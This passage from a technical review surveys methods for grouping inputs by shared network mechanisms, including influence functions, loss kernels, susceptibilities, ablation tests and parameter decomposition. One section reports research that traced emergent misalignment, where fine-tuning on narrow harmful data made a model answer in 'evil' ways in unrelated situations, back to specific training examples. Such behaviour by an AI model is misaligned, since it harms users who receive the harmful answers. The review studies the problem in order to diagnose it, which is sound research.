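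By contrast, passages had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. The influence scores suggest that these models learned "the first president was George Washington" and "George Washington was the first president" largely separately, although a person would group them together.

Grosse and colleagues also report that the top passages found by the plain inner product had no noticeable relationship to the prompt. This supports using the curvature correction, but passages with very large gradient norms may have caused some of these poor matches.

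### Reasoning, facts and misbehaviour

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2025) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. A document often had a similar influence on different reasoning questions of the same type, whereas the influential documents for factual questions were mostly different for each question. So questions that require the same procedure seem to form a group, although similar wording could explain part of the pattern. Finding the source of a fact was harder. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, a document supporting the fact was among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

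Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC with plain cosine similarity and with TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients. All three methods used normalised gradients, so the differences in their results aren't due to very long gradients. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and plain cosine similarity was consistently the weakest.

They scored each training sentence by its influence on a correct sentence minus its influence on an incorrect twin, such as "The boy hurt herself". This subtracts most of what the two sentences share. For some patterns, the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant training data. Even with the subtraction, the share of the top ten sentences that contained the target varied widely:

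| Target | Best gradient method |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on mixed text | 35% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

A search by matching words found the reflexives perfectly, while influence appeared to fail badly. But a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee", which has no reflexive, may also teach a model which pronoun belongs with "boy". If we judge influence by human categories, retrieving that sentence counts as a mistake, even though part of the aim is to find groups that people wouldn't think of.

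Removing such sentences and retraining is a fairer test. Dai and colleagues did this for 15 grammatical patterns in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), considering only sentences that their filters for the pattern had not matched. Removing the most influential of these lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random, so at least some of the apparent mistakes reflect real dependence on those sentences.

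Other mistakes come from the method. When Sindlinger and colleagues examined the facts a model learned from Wikipedia, 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to dividing gradients by their length, which gives a large weight to a single name in a very short sentence.

Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, which is known as emergent misalignment. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) traced this misbehaviour to training examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmful and half benign, and ranked the examples by influence. After they removed the top-ranked examples and retrained the model, another language model rated its answers considerably less "evil".

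The gradient for a single test answer also reflects its wording, so Kowal and colleagues replaced the loss on that answer with an activation along a direction that tracks the trait. This version worked best on all four datasets. The same change could help researchers group inputs by whether they share the processing behind one chosen property. However, measuring each example's activation along that direction did about as well as ordinary influence functions in many settings and was 20 times faster, so the results don't show that finding this kind of data requires gradients.

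### Clustering by influence

In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) look for groups of errors that are "wrong for the same reason". They describe each test example by a list of every training example's influence on it, and count two errors as having the same cause if their lists are similar. Each list is as long as the training set, so they instead cluster the test examples by their curvature-weighted gradients, reduced to 100 numbers each. They prove that examples with similar reduced gradients also have similar influence lists.

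On a benchmark with 1,235 models and planted errors, this approach beat the previous best method in eight of nine settings. On an ordinary image classifier, it found a cluster of misclassified vine snakes and analogue clocks, a grouping that would not have been obvious from the images' labels or subjects. The training images that contributed most to these errors came from many classes, but all of them showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake.

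Wang and colleagues use loss gradients, which contain the residual, so the inputs in each cluster tend to share true and predicted labels. This weakens the evidence from another of their tests, in which they added a marker to every training X-ray from one age group. The method found a cluster of errors from that age group, and about 80% of the most harmful training images carried the marker. But every training image from that age group carried it, so grouping by label would have given much the same result.

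Clustering can also reveal differences within a set of training examples that their total influence hides. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, note that a set can have almost no combined influence either because each example matters little or because large effects cancel. They split such sets by clustering curvature-weighted gradients, then reweighted each cluster's contribution. This predicted the effect of removing a set better than adding up the influences did. Their models were small image classifiers, and the better predictions also depended on a more accurate estimate of the curvature, so the result is only indirect evidence that the clusters are meaningful.

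### Which criticisms matter for grouping

Most criticism of influence functions concerns how well they predict the results of retraining. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu et al., 2020) found the estimates fairly accurate in small, shallow networks but often wrong in deep ones such as ResNet-50. Accuracy depended on the network's depth and width, the strength of weight decay and the choice of test example. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran et al., 2023) repeated such experiments and suggested that the procedures for checking the estimates may have caused some of the fragility.

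Bae and colleagues (2022) gave a more satisfying explanation in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* Most of the error arises because a large network has no unique minimum and because training stops early. They showed that the usual damped estimate approximates a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. This function starts from the trained network and changes the weight on one example, while penalising changes to the network's parameters and to its outputs on the training data.

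Measuring what else changes when we push the network on one input, while trying to keep the rest of its behaviour fixed, suits grouping better than retraining does. Retraining could produce a network with different mechanisms, and its results vary with the random seed. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC matched the response function better than the plain inner product did in every test, including one on an 810-million-parameter language model. They expect influence functions to miss the formation of new circuits during training, but this matters little for grouping inputs in a finished network.

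The doubts about influence functions in language models are harder to dismiss. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several findings that influence estimates correspond only weakly to the effects of deleting or upweighting examples in these models. Kowal and colleagues cite evidence that large influence scores can accompany negligible changes in behaviour. Groups of inputs based on these scores could still be sound if the only problem is that retraining differs from a local change to the model, but there is little reason to trust them if the scores also fail to predict the effects of a local change. Researchers can test those predictions directly by making a small, constrained update on one input and measuring the losses on the others.

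*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods can give an incomplete picture, and that someone could pick the method that supports their preferred claim. The same could happen when grouping inputs, so a group that appears with both EK-FAC and TRAK deserves more confidence than a group that appears with only one.

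Damping is probably the most important choice to check, since changing it can make the two inputs in the example look either unrelated or nearly alike. Repeating the clustering with several values of λ would show which groups depend on it. Bayesian influence functions sample nearby weights instead of inverting the Hessian, but they still require a similar choice. In the approximation that Keenan and colleagues use, the setting that keeps the samples close to the trained weights appears in the formula where λ does.

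## Similarity measured by perturbing the weights

We can also find out which inputs depend on the same weights by randomly changing the weights many times and recording the loss on every input each time. If the same changes make a network worse at recognising two different horses, and other changes affect neither, the network probably relies on the same weights for both. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) use this idea to build a kernel in *The Loss Kernel*. They perturb the weights in ways that keep the training loss low, and call two inputs similar if their losses rise and fall together.

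### Why one setting of the weights can mislead

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. For instance, rescaling unit 1 in the small example network left every output unchanged but altered the gradient similarities. Statisticians call models with this kind of redundancy singular. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory studies the whole set of weight settings with nearly the lowest loss, because a feature of one setting may only reflect where training happened to stop.

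Redundancy is also why classical influence functions need damping before they can invert the Hessian. Sampling from the low-loss set avoids inverting anything.

The full set is too large to explore and includes networks that solve the task in other ways, so researchers sample only near the trained weights.

### Drawing the samples

Let θ* be the trained weights and R(θ) the average training loss. The sampling distribution gives each setting θ a probability density proportional to

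exp(−b R(θ) − (c/2)‖θ − θ*‖²)

The low-loss term, with strength b, makes settings with a high training loss unlikely. The stay-close term, with strength c, makes settings far from θ* unlikely. If c is 4,000, a weight that has no effect on the training loss varies with a standard deviation of 1/√4,000, or about 0.016.

To draw from this distribution, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise:

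1. Start at θ*.
2. Estimate the gradient of R on a small random batch of training examples.
3. Replace θ with θ − (ε/2)(b∇R(θ) + c(θ − θ*)) plus noise. Here ε is the step size, and the noise for each weight comes from a normal distribution with variance ε.
4. Run the network with the new weights on every input of interest and record the losses.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 hundreds of times, usually in several independent chains, and discard the early steps.

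Each input has a loss trace, a list of its losses at the sampled weight settings. With small steps and long enough chains, these settings should follow the intended distribution. Kreer, Wu and colleagues warn in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) that the standard guarantees may not hold for neural networks, so the samples can be biased.

### Two uses of the same covariance

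Where a classical influence function uses the loss on an input z′ at a single setting of the weights, the Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues uses the average loss over the sampled settings. Giving a training example z extra weight h multiplies the density of each setting by exp(−hL(z, θ)), so settings with a high loss on z become rarer. If those settings also tend to have a high loss on z′, the average loss on z′ falls. The rate of change is exactly

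−Cov[L(z, θ), L(z′, θ)]

The loss kernel is the same covariance without the minus sign:

K(z, z′) = Cov[L(z, θ), L(z′, θ)]

The covariance can be computed for any two inputs, whether or not the network trained on them, and a matrix of these covariances is always positive semidefinite. Adam and colleagues usually divide the covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses to get a correlation between −1 and 1, which stops inputs whose losses vary a lot from dominating.

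### The link to gradients

Close to θ*, we can treat the average training loss as a quadratic function and the loss on each input as a linear one. The sampling distribution is then a normal distribution with covariance matrix (bH + cI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of R and I is the identity matrix. This gives

K(z, z′) ≈ gᵀ(bH + cI)⁻¹g′

where g and g′ are the two loss gradients. This is a damped influence function with damping λ = c/b, up to a constant factor. The choice of c and b therefore matters as much as the choice of damping.

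If the stay-close term is much stronger than the low-loss term, bH becomes negligible and the correlation turns into the plain cosine of the two loss gradients. Adam and colleagues set b to 20 and c to 4,000 in their main ImageNet experiment, so λ was 200. By this formula, any direction with curvature well below 200 gets roughly the same weight as in the plain cosine. They do not report the curvature, so it is unclear how much their kernel differs from the plain cosine.

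The formula also connects loss traces to random projection. To first order, each sampled setting of the weights changes an input's loss by the dot product of that input's gradient and a random perturbation, which is the same for every input. A trace of 1,000 losses therefore works like a random projection of the gradient to 1,000 numbers. If the samples were independent, the typical error in a correlation near zero would be about 0.03. The real error is larger because successive samples in a chain resemble each other.

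Sampling only partly removes the dependence on arbitrary details. It helps when a tiny change to one weight makes a cosine jump, as happened in the example network. If the perturbations are much larger than that change, the old and new settings have almost the same neighbourhood, and so almost the same loss kernel. But the stay-close term measures ordinary distance from one particular point, so rescaling unit 1 still changes the kernel. Adam and colleagues hope that a version defined for unlimited training data could avoid this problem, though they have not worked one out.

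### What the higher-order terms add

The next term in the expansion is

½ tr(H_z Σ H_z′ Σ), with Σ = (bH + cI)⁻¹

where H_z and H_z′ are the Hessians of the loss on each input alone, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. It is large when both losses curve sharply in the same directions, so it can reveal a connection between inputs whose loss gradients are zero.

The example network shows the effect. Suppose only the two output weights can vary, the loss is half the squared error, and the network fits its three training examples A, C and D exactly. All three loss gradients are zero, so influence functions detect nothing. The losses still vary when the weights move, with these correlations:

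| Sampling | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Stay-close term only | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both terms, with b = 3c | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Low-loss term only | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first row matches how the network works, because A and C use different units and D uses both. The low-loss term links A to C through D, because the loss on D stays low only if one output weight falls when the other rises. The errors on A and C therefore tend to grow together, even though they share no unit. With the low-loss term alone, every pair has the same correlation, so the groups disappear.

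The expansion assumes a model without redundant directions, so it is only a guide for neural networks. Keenan and colleagues, who use this kind of sampling to look for unusual inputs, make the same reservation. The covariance itself doesn't need the assumption. It is uncertain whether the extra terms help in practice. Kreer and colleagues predicted the results of retraining a small image classifier on random subsets of its data. Their method did about as well as EK-FAC overall and slightly better when the subsets were small. They say the higher-order terms may explain the difference, but errors in EK-FAC's approximation could also explain it.

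### Addition and division modulo 97

Adam and colleagues first tested the loss kernel on a two-layer transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. They computed the correlations among 10,000 inputs, half from each task, and drew a UMAP plot using 1 minus the correlation as the distance. The plot separated addition from division and showed a small third group, divisions whose dividend is zero. Covariances between an addition and a division were very close to zero, while those within a task were much larger.

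Their theory predicts this if the two tasks have disjoint mechanisms. Suppose the weights split into two sets, with the loss on every addition depending only on the first set and the loss on every division depending only on the second. The training loss and the squared distance in the stay-close term are then each a sum of two parts, one for each set. Sampling therefore moves the two sets independently, and the covariance between an addition and a division is exactly zero.

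The converse doesn't hold. In the two-parameter example, the influence score is zero even though both inputs depend on both parameters. Adam and colleagues acknowledge they don't understand the transformer well enough to say whether its mechanisms are disjoint. They also think it may be unrealistic to expect mechanisms to occupy separate weights, because so many neurons are polysemantic.

The test was also easy. Addition and division used separate sets of tokens, so anyone could sort the inputs perfectly by looking at the tokens, and each task had its own input embeddings regardless of what the later layers did. A single score per input, based on how much its loss rose on average, already separated the tasks with an AUROC of 0.931. The covariances may therefore add little information beyond a difference in how fragile the two tasks are. A harder test would use the same number tokens for both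 tasks and distinguish them only by a single operation symbol.

When the dividend is zero, the answer is always zero and the network can ignore the divisor, so it could plausibly use a separate shortcut for these inputs. Their shared answer can't fully explain why they form a group, because the other answers did not form separate groups. But these inputs share both a dividend and an answer, unlike the inputs for any other division answer, so the group could reflect that overlap instead of a shortcut.

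### Photographs and the WordNet hierarchy

The larger experiment used Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Adam and colleagues computed the loss kernel for 10,000 images that the network had not trained on. The resulting map had animals on one side and objects on the other, with fruit and vegetables in between. Dogs, primates, birds, insects, musical instruments and vehicles each had their own region. ImageNet's class names come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy of categories. An image's 30 most correlated neighbours were more likely than chance to share a WordNet category with it, especially at the middle levels of the hierarchy.

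The network learned most of this structure during training. Before training, the map had no coherent pattern. The division between animals and objects appeared first, then a cluster of dogs, then finer groups.

Class labels could still explain part of the result. The loss on an image depends on its label, and random changes to the output layer can raise or lower the loss on all images with the same label together. This effect is so strong that ten sampling steps on an untrained network recovered the labels perfectly. Adam and colleagues therefore removed the links between images with the same label before drawing the map. Keenan and colleagues take a similar precaution with images with the same predicted class.

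Related labels can still make images count as similar after those links are removed. If the network gives both terriers and spaniels some probability of being beagles, any change that raises the score for "beagle" raises the loss on both. Networks tend to confuse classes that are close in WordNet, so this alone could produce much of the hierarchy. Comparing the hierarchy with one built from the network's output probabilities would show how much the loss kernel adds.

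A smaller experiment is less open to this objection. Adam and colleagues trained Inception-v1 with random labels on 1,000 of the images, so the network could only memorise those labels. These images formed a distinct cluster, although they had neither a label nor a subject in common. Their losses varied about twice as much as those of other images, and this variance alone identified them with an AUROC of 0.958. The images may therefore cluster because memorised labels are easily disrupted. If any large disturbance to the weights makes the network forget what it memorised, the losses on all these images will rise together, even if the network stores each image in different weights.

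### Results on language models

Kreer and colleagues computed the correlation between Pythia-2.8B's losses on individual tokens. Some of the highest correlations were between "She" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals". These pairs have few letters in common, so similar spelling doesn't explain the correlations. However, they are selected examples, and comparing word embeddings would probably find them too.

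A quantitative test on a much smaller model, Pythia-14M, went badly. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned it 100 times on random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts and compared the resulting losses with each method's predictions:

| Method | Average rank correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Inner product of gradients | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.11 | 0.11 |

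The score of 0.11 was the best they found after a wide search over sampling settings. They blame the difficulty of sampling in language models and expect better samplers to close the gap. A method that predicts the results of retraining less well than the plain inner product could still group inputs well, but showing that would take other evidence.

### Sensitivity to the sampling settings

The strength of the stay-close term, c, can change what the groups have in common. When Adam and colleagues set c to 100 on ImageNet, the most correlated images tended to share colours, whereas at 1,300 the most correlated images tended to share WordNet categories. The kernel stabilised between about 900 and 1,500 and changed little at higher values.

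Kreer and colleagues suggest using such settings deliberately, to study a model at different resolutions. A less appealing explanation is that weak settings damage the network. At c = 100, a weight that doesn't affect the training loss varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is large for many networks. The colour groups might then describe a network that can no longer make finer distinctions. The stability at high values of c is reassuring, but we would also expect it if the kernel were approaching the plain cosine of the gradients. Adam and colleagues do not compare the kernel with that cosine, which I think is the most important missing baseline.

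Results from a language model give some support to the worry about damage. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that standard settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they strengthened the stay-close term enough to preserve the predictions, the samples were just random noise around the trained weights, with no visible effect from the loss. In that case, the first-order formula reduces to ordinary gradient similarity.

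Ji and colleagues instead perturbed one component at a time by a fixed amount and checked whether the predictions still held. They almost always did when the perturbation was about 2.5% of a weight's typical size. At 20%, they held under all 256 perturbations for only about half of the combinations of component and training checkpoint. Where the predictions held, the average loss was almost exactly quadratic. The remainder after accounting for curvature mostly followed a trend shared by the whole model, so it gave little information about any one component.

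Their study covers one model on a bracket-matching task, and it measures average losses, not similarities between inputs. The ImageNet sampling may have disrupted the network much less. Still, anyone who uses a loss kernel should report how far the network's accuracy falls during sampling, and check whether the groups persist when c changes.

### Cost and model size

Computing the ImageNet kernel took three hours on four A100 processors. The main computation is running the network on every input at every sampled setting of the weights, which came to about 75 million runs for 7,500 settings and 10,000 images. Storage is much less of a problem than with gradients, because 1,000 losses for each of 10,000 inputs take up only 40 megabytes, regardless of model size.

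Sampling can be faster or slower than EK-FAC, depending on the model and the number of comparisons. Kreer and colleagues found EK-FAC about five times faster on an image classifier with two million parameters. On the largest Pythia models they tested, sampling was about a hundred times faster for 400 training passages and 18 queries, because EK-FAC first has to estimate the curvature. That estimate can be reused, so EK-FAC compares better as the number of queries grows. Sampling has an advantage for individual tokens, because the same runs of the network give the loss on every token.

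The method can be run on language models with billions of parameters, but it is slow. Using 1,000 samples, Keenan and colleagues took almost seven hours on one H100 processor to process 939 inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, or about 26 seconds per input. Their results for an image model were stable with about 250 samples, so shorter runs may be enough.

The largest model sampled in any of these studies is a reward model with nine billion parameters, trained to score a chatbot's answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied a closely related method to find the training examples that made it prefer long and heavily formatted answers. They then used the results to retrain a version with 27 billion parameters, without sampling from it. The largest model in the loss kernel's own experiments is Inception-v1, which has a few million parameters.

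## Whether a component performs one function within a group

The measures in the earlier sections compare two inputs across all the weights, so a high score doesn't show which part of the network processes them similarly. Susceptibilities instead give each input a profile with one number per component, usually an attention head. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) grouped 780,000 token sequences by their profiles in Pythia-14M, a very small language model.

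### One number per component

Each input is a context x together with the token y that follows it. Write ℓ(x, y) for the model's loss on that token and L for its average loss. The susceptibility of component C is

χ_C(x, y) = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ(x, y) − L]

where φ_C is the rise in the average loss when only C's weights move and all the others keep their trained values. The covariance runs over weight settings sampled near the trained ones with Langevin dynamics, as for the loss kernel. It estimates how C would respond if this token counted for slightly more in the data. A negative value means that changes to C that raise the average loss raise the loss on this token even more, so the prediction depends on C more than most predictions do. A positive value means it depends on C less.

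In the small example network, we can treat the two hidden units as components, let only their output weights vary, and use half the squared error as the loss. Moving unit 1's output weight by a adds a²/2 to the loss on A and on D, nothing to the loss on C, and a²/3 to the average. Up to a common factor, the profiles are:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −1 |

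The table shows that A depends on unit 1, C on unit 2, and D on both. In Pythia-14M, each profile has 32 numbers.

### Finding clusters by conductance

Gordon and colleagues took 60,000 sequences from each of 13 parts of The Pile. They put the components on a common scale and subtracted each profile's average, because otherwise variation common to all the sequences would dominate the distances. They then linked each sequence to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer pairs.

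A good cluster in such a network of links has few connections to the outside. Its conductance is the share of its members' link weight that leads out of the cluster, so 0 means complete separation and a random set scores about 1. (For a set that holds more than half of the link weight, the formula divides by the weight of the remainder instead.) The search for clusters works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting sequence.
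2. Follow a random walk along the links that occasionally jumps back to the start, and rank the sequences by how often the walk visits them.
3. Cut the ranking at the point where the sequences above the cut have the lowest conductance.
4. Reject the result if it has fewer than 20 members, or if it includes nearly everything the walk reached, which happens in the dense middle of the data.
5. Set aside the sequences just dealt with and start again, until fewer than 0.1% remain.

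This produced 510 clusters with an average of 976 members. If the clusters don't overlap, they cover about 64% of the sequences. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the clusters, and people checked the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted over 90% of their members.

The same token often appears in different clusters when its role differs. The asterisk appears in one set of clusters as a multiplication sign and in another as formatting for emphasis. The slash has separate clusters for fractions, dates and web addresses. Different tokens also share clusters. The variable names h, u, y, o and w form one cluster when they follow a multiplication sign, and "will", "must", "should" and "would" form another when they follow a subject.

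Gordon and colleagues take these examples as signs of distinct computational mechanisms, but simpler methods could produce some of the same groups. Counting the surrounding words would separate algebra from formatted prose, and grouping tokens by the one before them would also put the variable names together. The separation of opening from closing quotation marks is more impressive, since both occur in the same texts.

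When Gordon and colleagues removed the low-loss term from the sampling, leaving plain random noise, they found only 288 clusters, with 567 members on average, and the opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. This suggests that the shape of the loss contributes to the grouping, although having more clusters isn't better in itself.

### Agreement with autoencoders and larger models

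Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a sparse autoencoder feature. Gordon and colleagues counted a match if a feature was unusually active on the final token in at least 80% of the sampled members. Almost all the matched features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters. But the search covered three autoencoders with 32,768 features each, so a matching feature might exist for almost any set of tokens with an obvious theme. Running the same search on groups formed only by token and subject would give a baseline for the 50.8%. The autoencoders also came from a different model, Pythia-70M, which could have lowered the match rate.

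The clusters persist in larger models. When Gordon and colleagues rebuilt the links from the profiles of models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the original clusters still had conductance well below that of random sets. Searching for new clusters in those models found fewer:

| Size of Pythia model | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | 510 | 358 | 254 | 311 | 241 | 249 |
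| Numbers in each profile | 32 | 56 | 56 | 158 | 410 | 410 |

Larger models presumably have more functions, not fewer, so the number of clusters doesn't measure the number of functions. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, that distances between long profiles are noisier, and that responses to many more patterns may blur the clusters together.

### What a shared profile leaves open

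A susceptibility measures how strongly a prediction depends on a component, not what the component does, so head 10.2 of GPT-2 Small could have the same susceptibility for digit copying and for web addresses. The two kinds of text might still fall into different clusters, but only because of the other heads' susceptibilities. Two clusters can also differ in the susceptibilities of many components while one head does the same job in both.

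The theory behind the clusters raises another doubt. Gordon and colleagues break the next-token probabilities of the text into modes, which are patterns that link certain contexts to certain continuations. They show that a profile is a weighted sum of the model's responses to these modes, minus a constant:

χ(x, y) = Σ s_αβ(x, y) χ_αβ − χ̄

The weight s_αβ measures how far context pattern α and continuation pattern β account for this token. It depends only on the data, while the response χ_αβ depends on the model. Two sequences with nearly the same weights will therefore have nearly the same profile in any model of this kind. The model determines which differences show up, because a pattern it has not learned produces almost no response. A cluster can thus reflect a regularity of written English or code as much as the way one network handles it. The clusters also persist across model sizes,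 which fits this explanation.

Measures based on small changes to the weights also don't always agree with the effect of removing a component. Ji and colleagues ranked all 144 attention heads and MLP layers of Pythia-1B by a sampling-based measure of how tightly the data constrain their weights, and by the effect of removing them. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Their measure is related to susceptibilities but not identical to them, so this result is a reason to test the clusters directly, not a refutation of them.

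### What would show a single function

Suppose we suspect that one head, on the cluster of variable names, tells the model which letter the problem uses. Several tests together would support this:

- Remove the head. The loss should rise more on the cluster than on random groups of inputs of the same size, and more than when we remove other heads from the same layer.
- Swap the head's output. If we run the model on a problem about h but insert the head's output from a problem about u, the model should now favour u.
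- Keep only the supposed function and remove everything else the head does, as McDougall and colleagues did for copy suppression. The predictions on the cluster should survive.
- Repeat all of this on sequences that played no part in forming the cluster or choosing the head.

Removing the head can only show that it matters. The swap is more informative because it tests a specific prediction of how the output will change, not just whether it gets worse. Replacing the head's output with its average over the group is less reliable. If the head writes the same thing on every member, the average equals the original, so the replacement changes nothing even when the model needs that output. Gordon and colleagues don't run such tests on their clusters, so it is unknown how many of the 510 are contexts for any particular head.

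Even simple removal is easy to get wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that a natural implementation acts after the layer has mixed its heads, so it doesn't isolate one head. The performance measure must also be able to register a change. With those problems fixed, five heads had larger effects on new data than random heads and other heads in the same layer, but the evidence that these effects were specific to the task was not robust.

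Removing one head at a time can also miss a function that several heads share. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing four heads from a transformer's first layer lowered accuracy on a test task from 84.3% to 15.1%. Removing any one of them left accuracy between 59.6% and 83.1%, and removing four other heads from the layer had almost no effect.

### Removal tests on discovered groups

In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) tested whether clustering can find heads that work together. The method groups heads that tend to focus sharply on the same inputs. Xu lists three explanations for such a group: the heads carry out a function jointly, they merely respond to the same upstream signal, or they add a similar bias that the rest of the network cancels. To tell these apart, Xu removed each group and compared the damage with the damage from removing five random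 sets of the same size.

The last two rows of the table concern OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. For this model, Xu also grouped the inputs by their route through the subnetworks and looked for heads that went together within one group of 637 inputs.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
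| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMoE, natural, inside the input group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| OLMoE, natural, outside the input group | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 |

Xu counts the first four as successes. In the second, the loss hardly moved, but accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%. The correct token's score also fell far more than it did with random heads. The synthetic tests are weaker evidence than they look, because OLMo got only 1% of those predictions right to begin with.

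The OLMoE result is the most relevant to contexts because it starts from a group of inputs. The heads found within that group matched known types of head better than those found in any of ten random divisions of the inputs, so the grouping passed a reasonable statistical check. But removing these heads improved the predictions, and more so outside the group than inside it. If the heads performed a needed function on those inputs, removing them should have made the predictions worse, especially inside the group. The test covered only one set of heads, spread over eight layers, and removing random heads also lowered the loss on natural text in all three models, which suggests that the chosen predictions were unusual. Still, the result shows that a group can pass a statistical check without being a context for the components found in it.

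Breaking the damage down by type of input gives more information about what the heads do. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a cluster of heads that write information about position. Removing that information raised the loss by 0.0117, about ten times as much as removing a random part of the same size. The loss rose by 0.028 for tokens inside numbers and by 0.016 at the start of words, hardly changed for punctuation, and fell slightly for the later pieces of words. This pattern is consistent with the heads helping the model move forward through a sequence, and is evidence against their helping it assemble words from pieces.

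Ji and colleagues tested what information components pass on. They identified the part of the activations that records which brackets are still open, and deleted it from the outputs of the components that write it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting random parts of equal size left it at about 60%. This is good evidence that the components perform a specific function, but the researchers designed the inputs and knew which algorithm to look for.

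In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) tested both removing and keeping channels (neurons that share a filter) in the image classifier ResNet-50. They looked for sets of channels that tend to contribute to the output together. Removing 2% of the channels, picked from the two sets most associated with black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that could recognise little besides black widows. Across the 1,000 classes, choosing channels by their contributions also worked better than choosing them by their activations. However, each group of inputs was an ImageNet class, so the result doesn't show that the method can discover contexts people hadn't already named.

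### Regions with the same active units

We can also group inputs by putting a border wherever a unit switches on or off, instead of measuring similarity. In a network with ReLU units, each pattern of active and inactive units defines a region of inputs, called a polytope, within which the network computes one linear function plus a constant. The small example network has four regions: it computes x1 + x2 when both units are active, x1 or x2 when only one is, and 0 when neither is. A, C and D are each in a different region.

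In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues propose these regions as a remedy for polysemantic neurons and directions. They claim that a direction with several meanings passes through several groups of neighbouring regions and has one meaning within each group. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units, so there are too many to study one by one. Black and colleagues instead give each region a code, with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one, and cluster inputs whose codes differ in few places.

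In GPT-2, these clusters often had a recognisable theme, such as different words for groups of patients in medical trials. In an image classifier, region borders were slightly denser between pictures of different classes than between those of the same class. This gap grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network.

The claim about meaning is harder to assess, because it is almost certain to hold if the regions are small enough. Black and colleagues argue that any small enough part of the activation space should have one meaning, and they found clusters with single themes by grouping the activations directly. The BERT illusion also arose because nearby activations tend to share a meaning. Black and colleagues then used a standard factorisation method to look for useful directions in GPT-2 Small. These directions also mostly had a single meaning across regions, which weakens the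 case for needing regions at all.

"One function" has an exact meaning within a region, because every input there undergoes the same linear transformation. But that transformation can do several jobs at once. Black and colleagues are unsure whether the gain in accuracy justifies losing simple directions that are valid everywhere.

### Splitting the parameters instead of the inputs

Dividing the inputs can't help when one input uses several functions of the same head, as with the successor head that also forms acronyms. The alternative is to divide the component. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which writes the network's whole list of weights as a sum of parts. Training adjusts the parts to meet three conditions:

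- The parts add up to the original weights.
- On each input, a few parts are enough to reproduce the network's output. The method uses gradients to estimate which parts matter most, runs the network with only those, and penalises any difference in the output.
- Each part is simple, meaning that its weight matrices have low rank and it involves few layers.

Each part then has its own group of inputs, the ones for which the network needs that part, and one input can belong to many groups. In three toy models, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms with only a small error, including mechanisms that shared neurons or spanned layers.

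They contrast this with Quanta Discovery from Gradients and remark that "clustering gradients does not decompose them". In the small network, for example, the gradients with respect to the output weights are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for C and (1, 1) for D. Clustering finds three groups, although the network has only two units and D uses both. Ten mechanisms that can occur in any combination could produce 1,023 groups, whereas a decomposition would need only ten parts.

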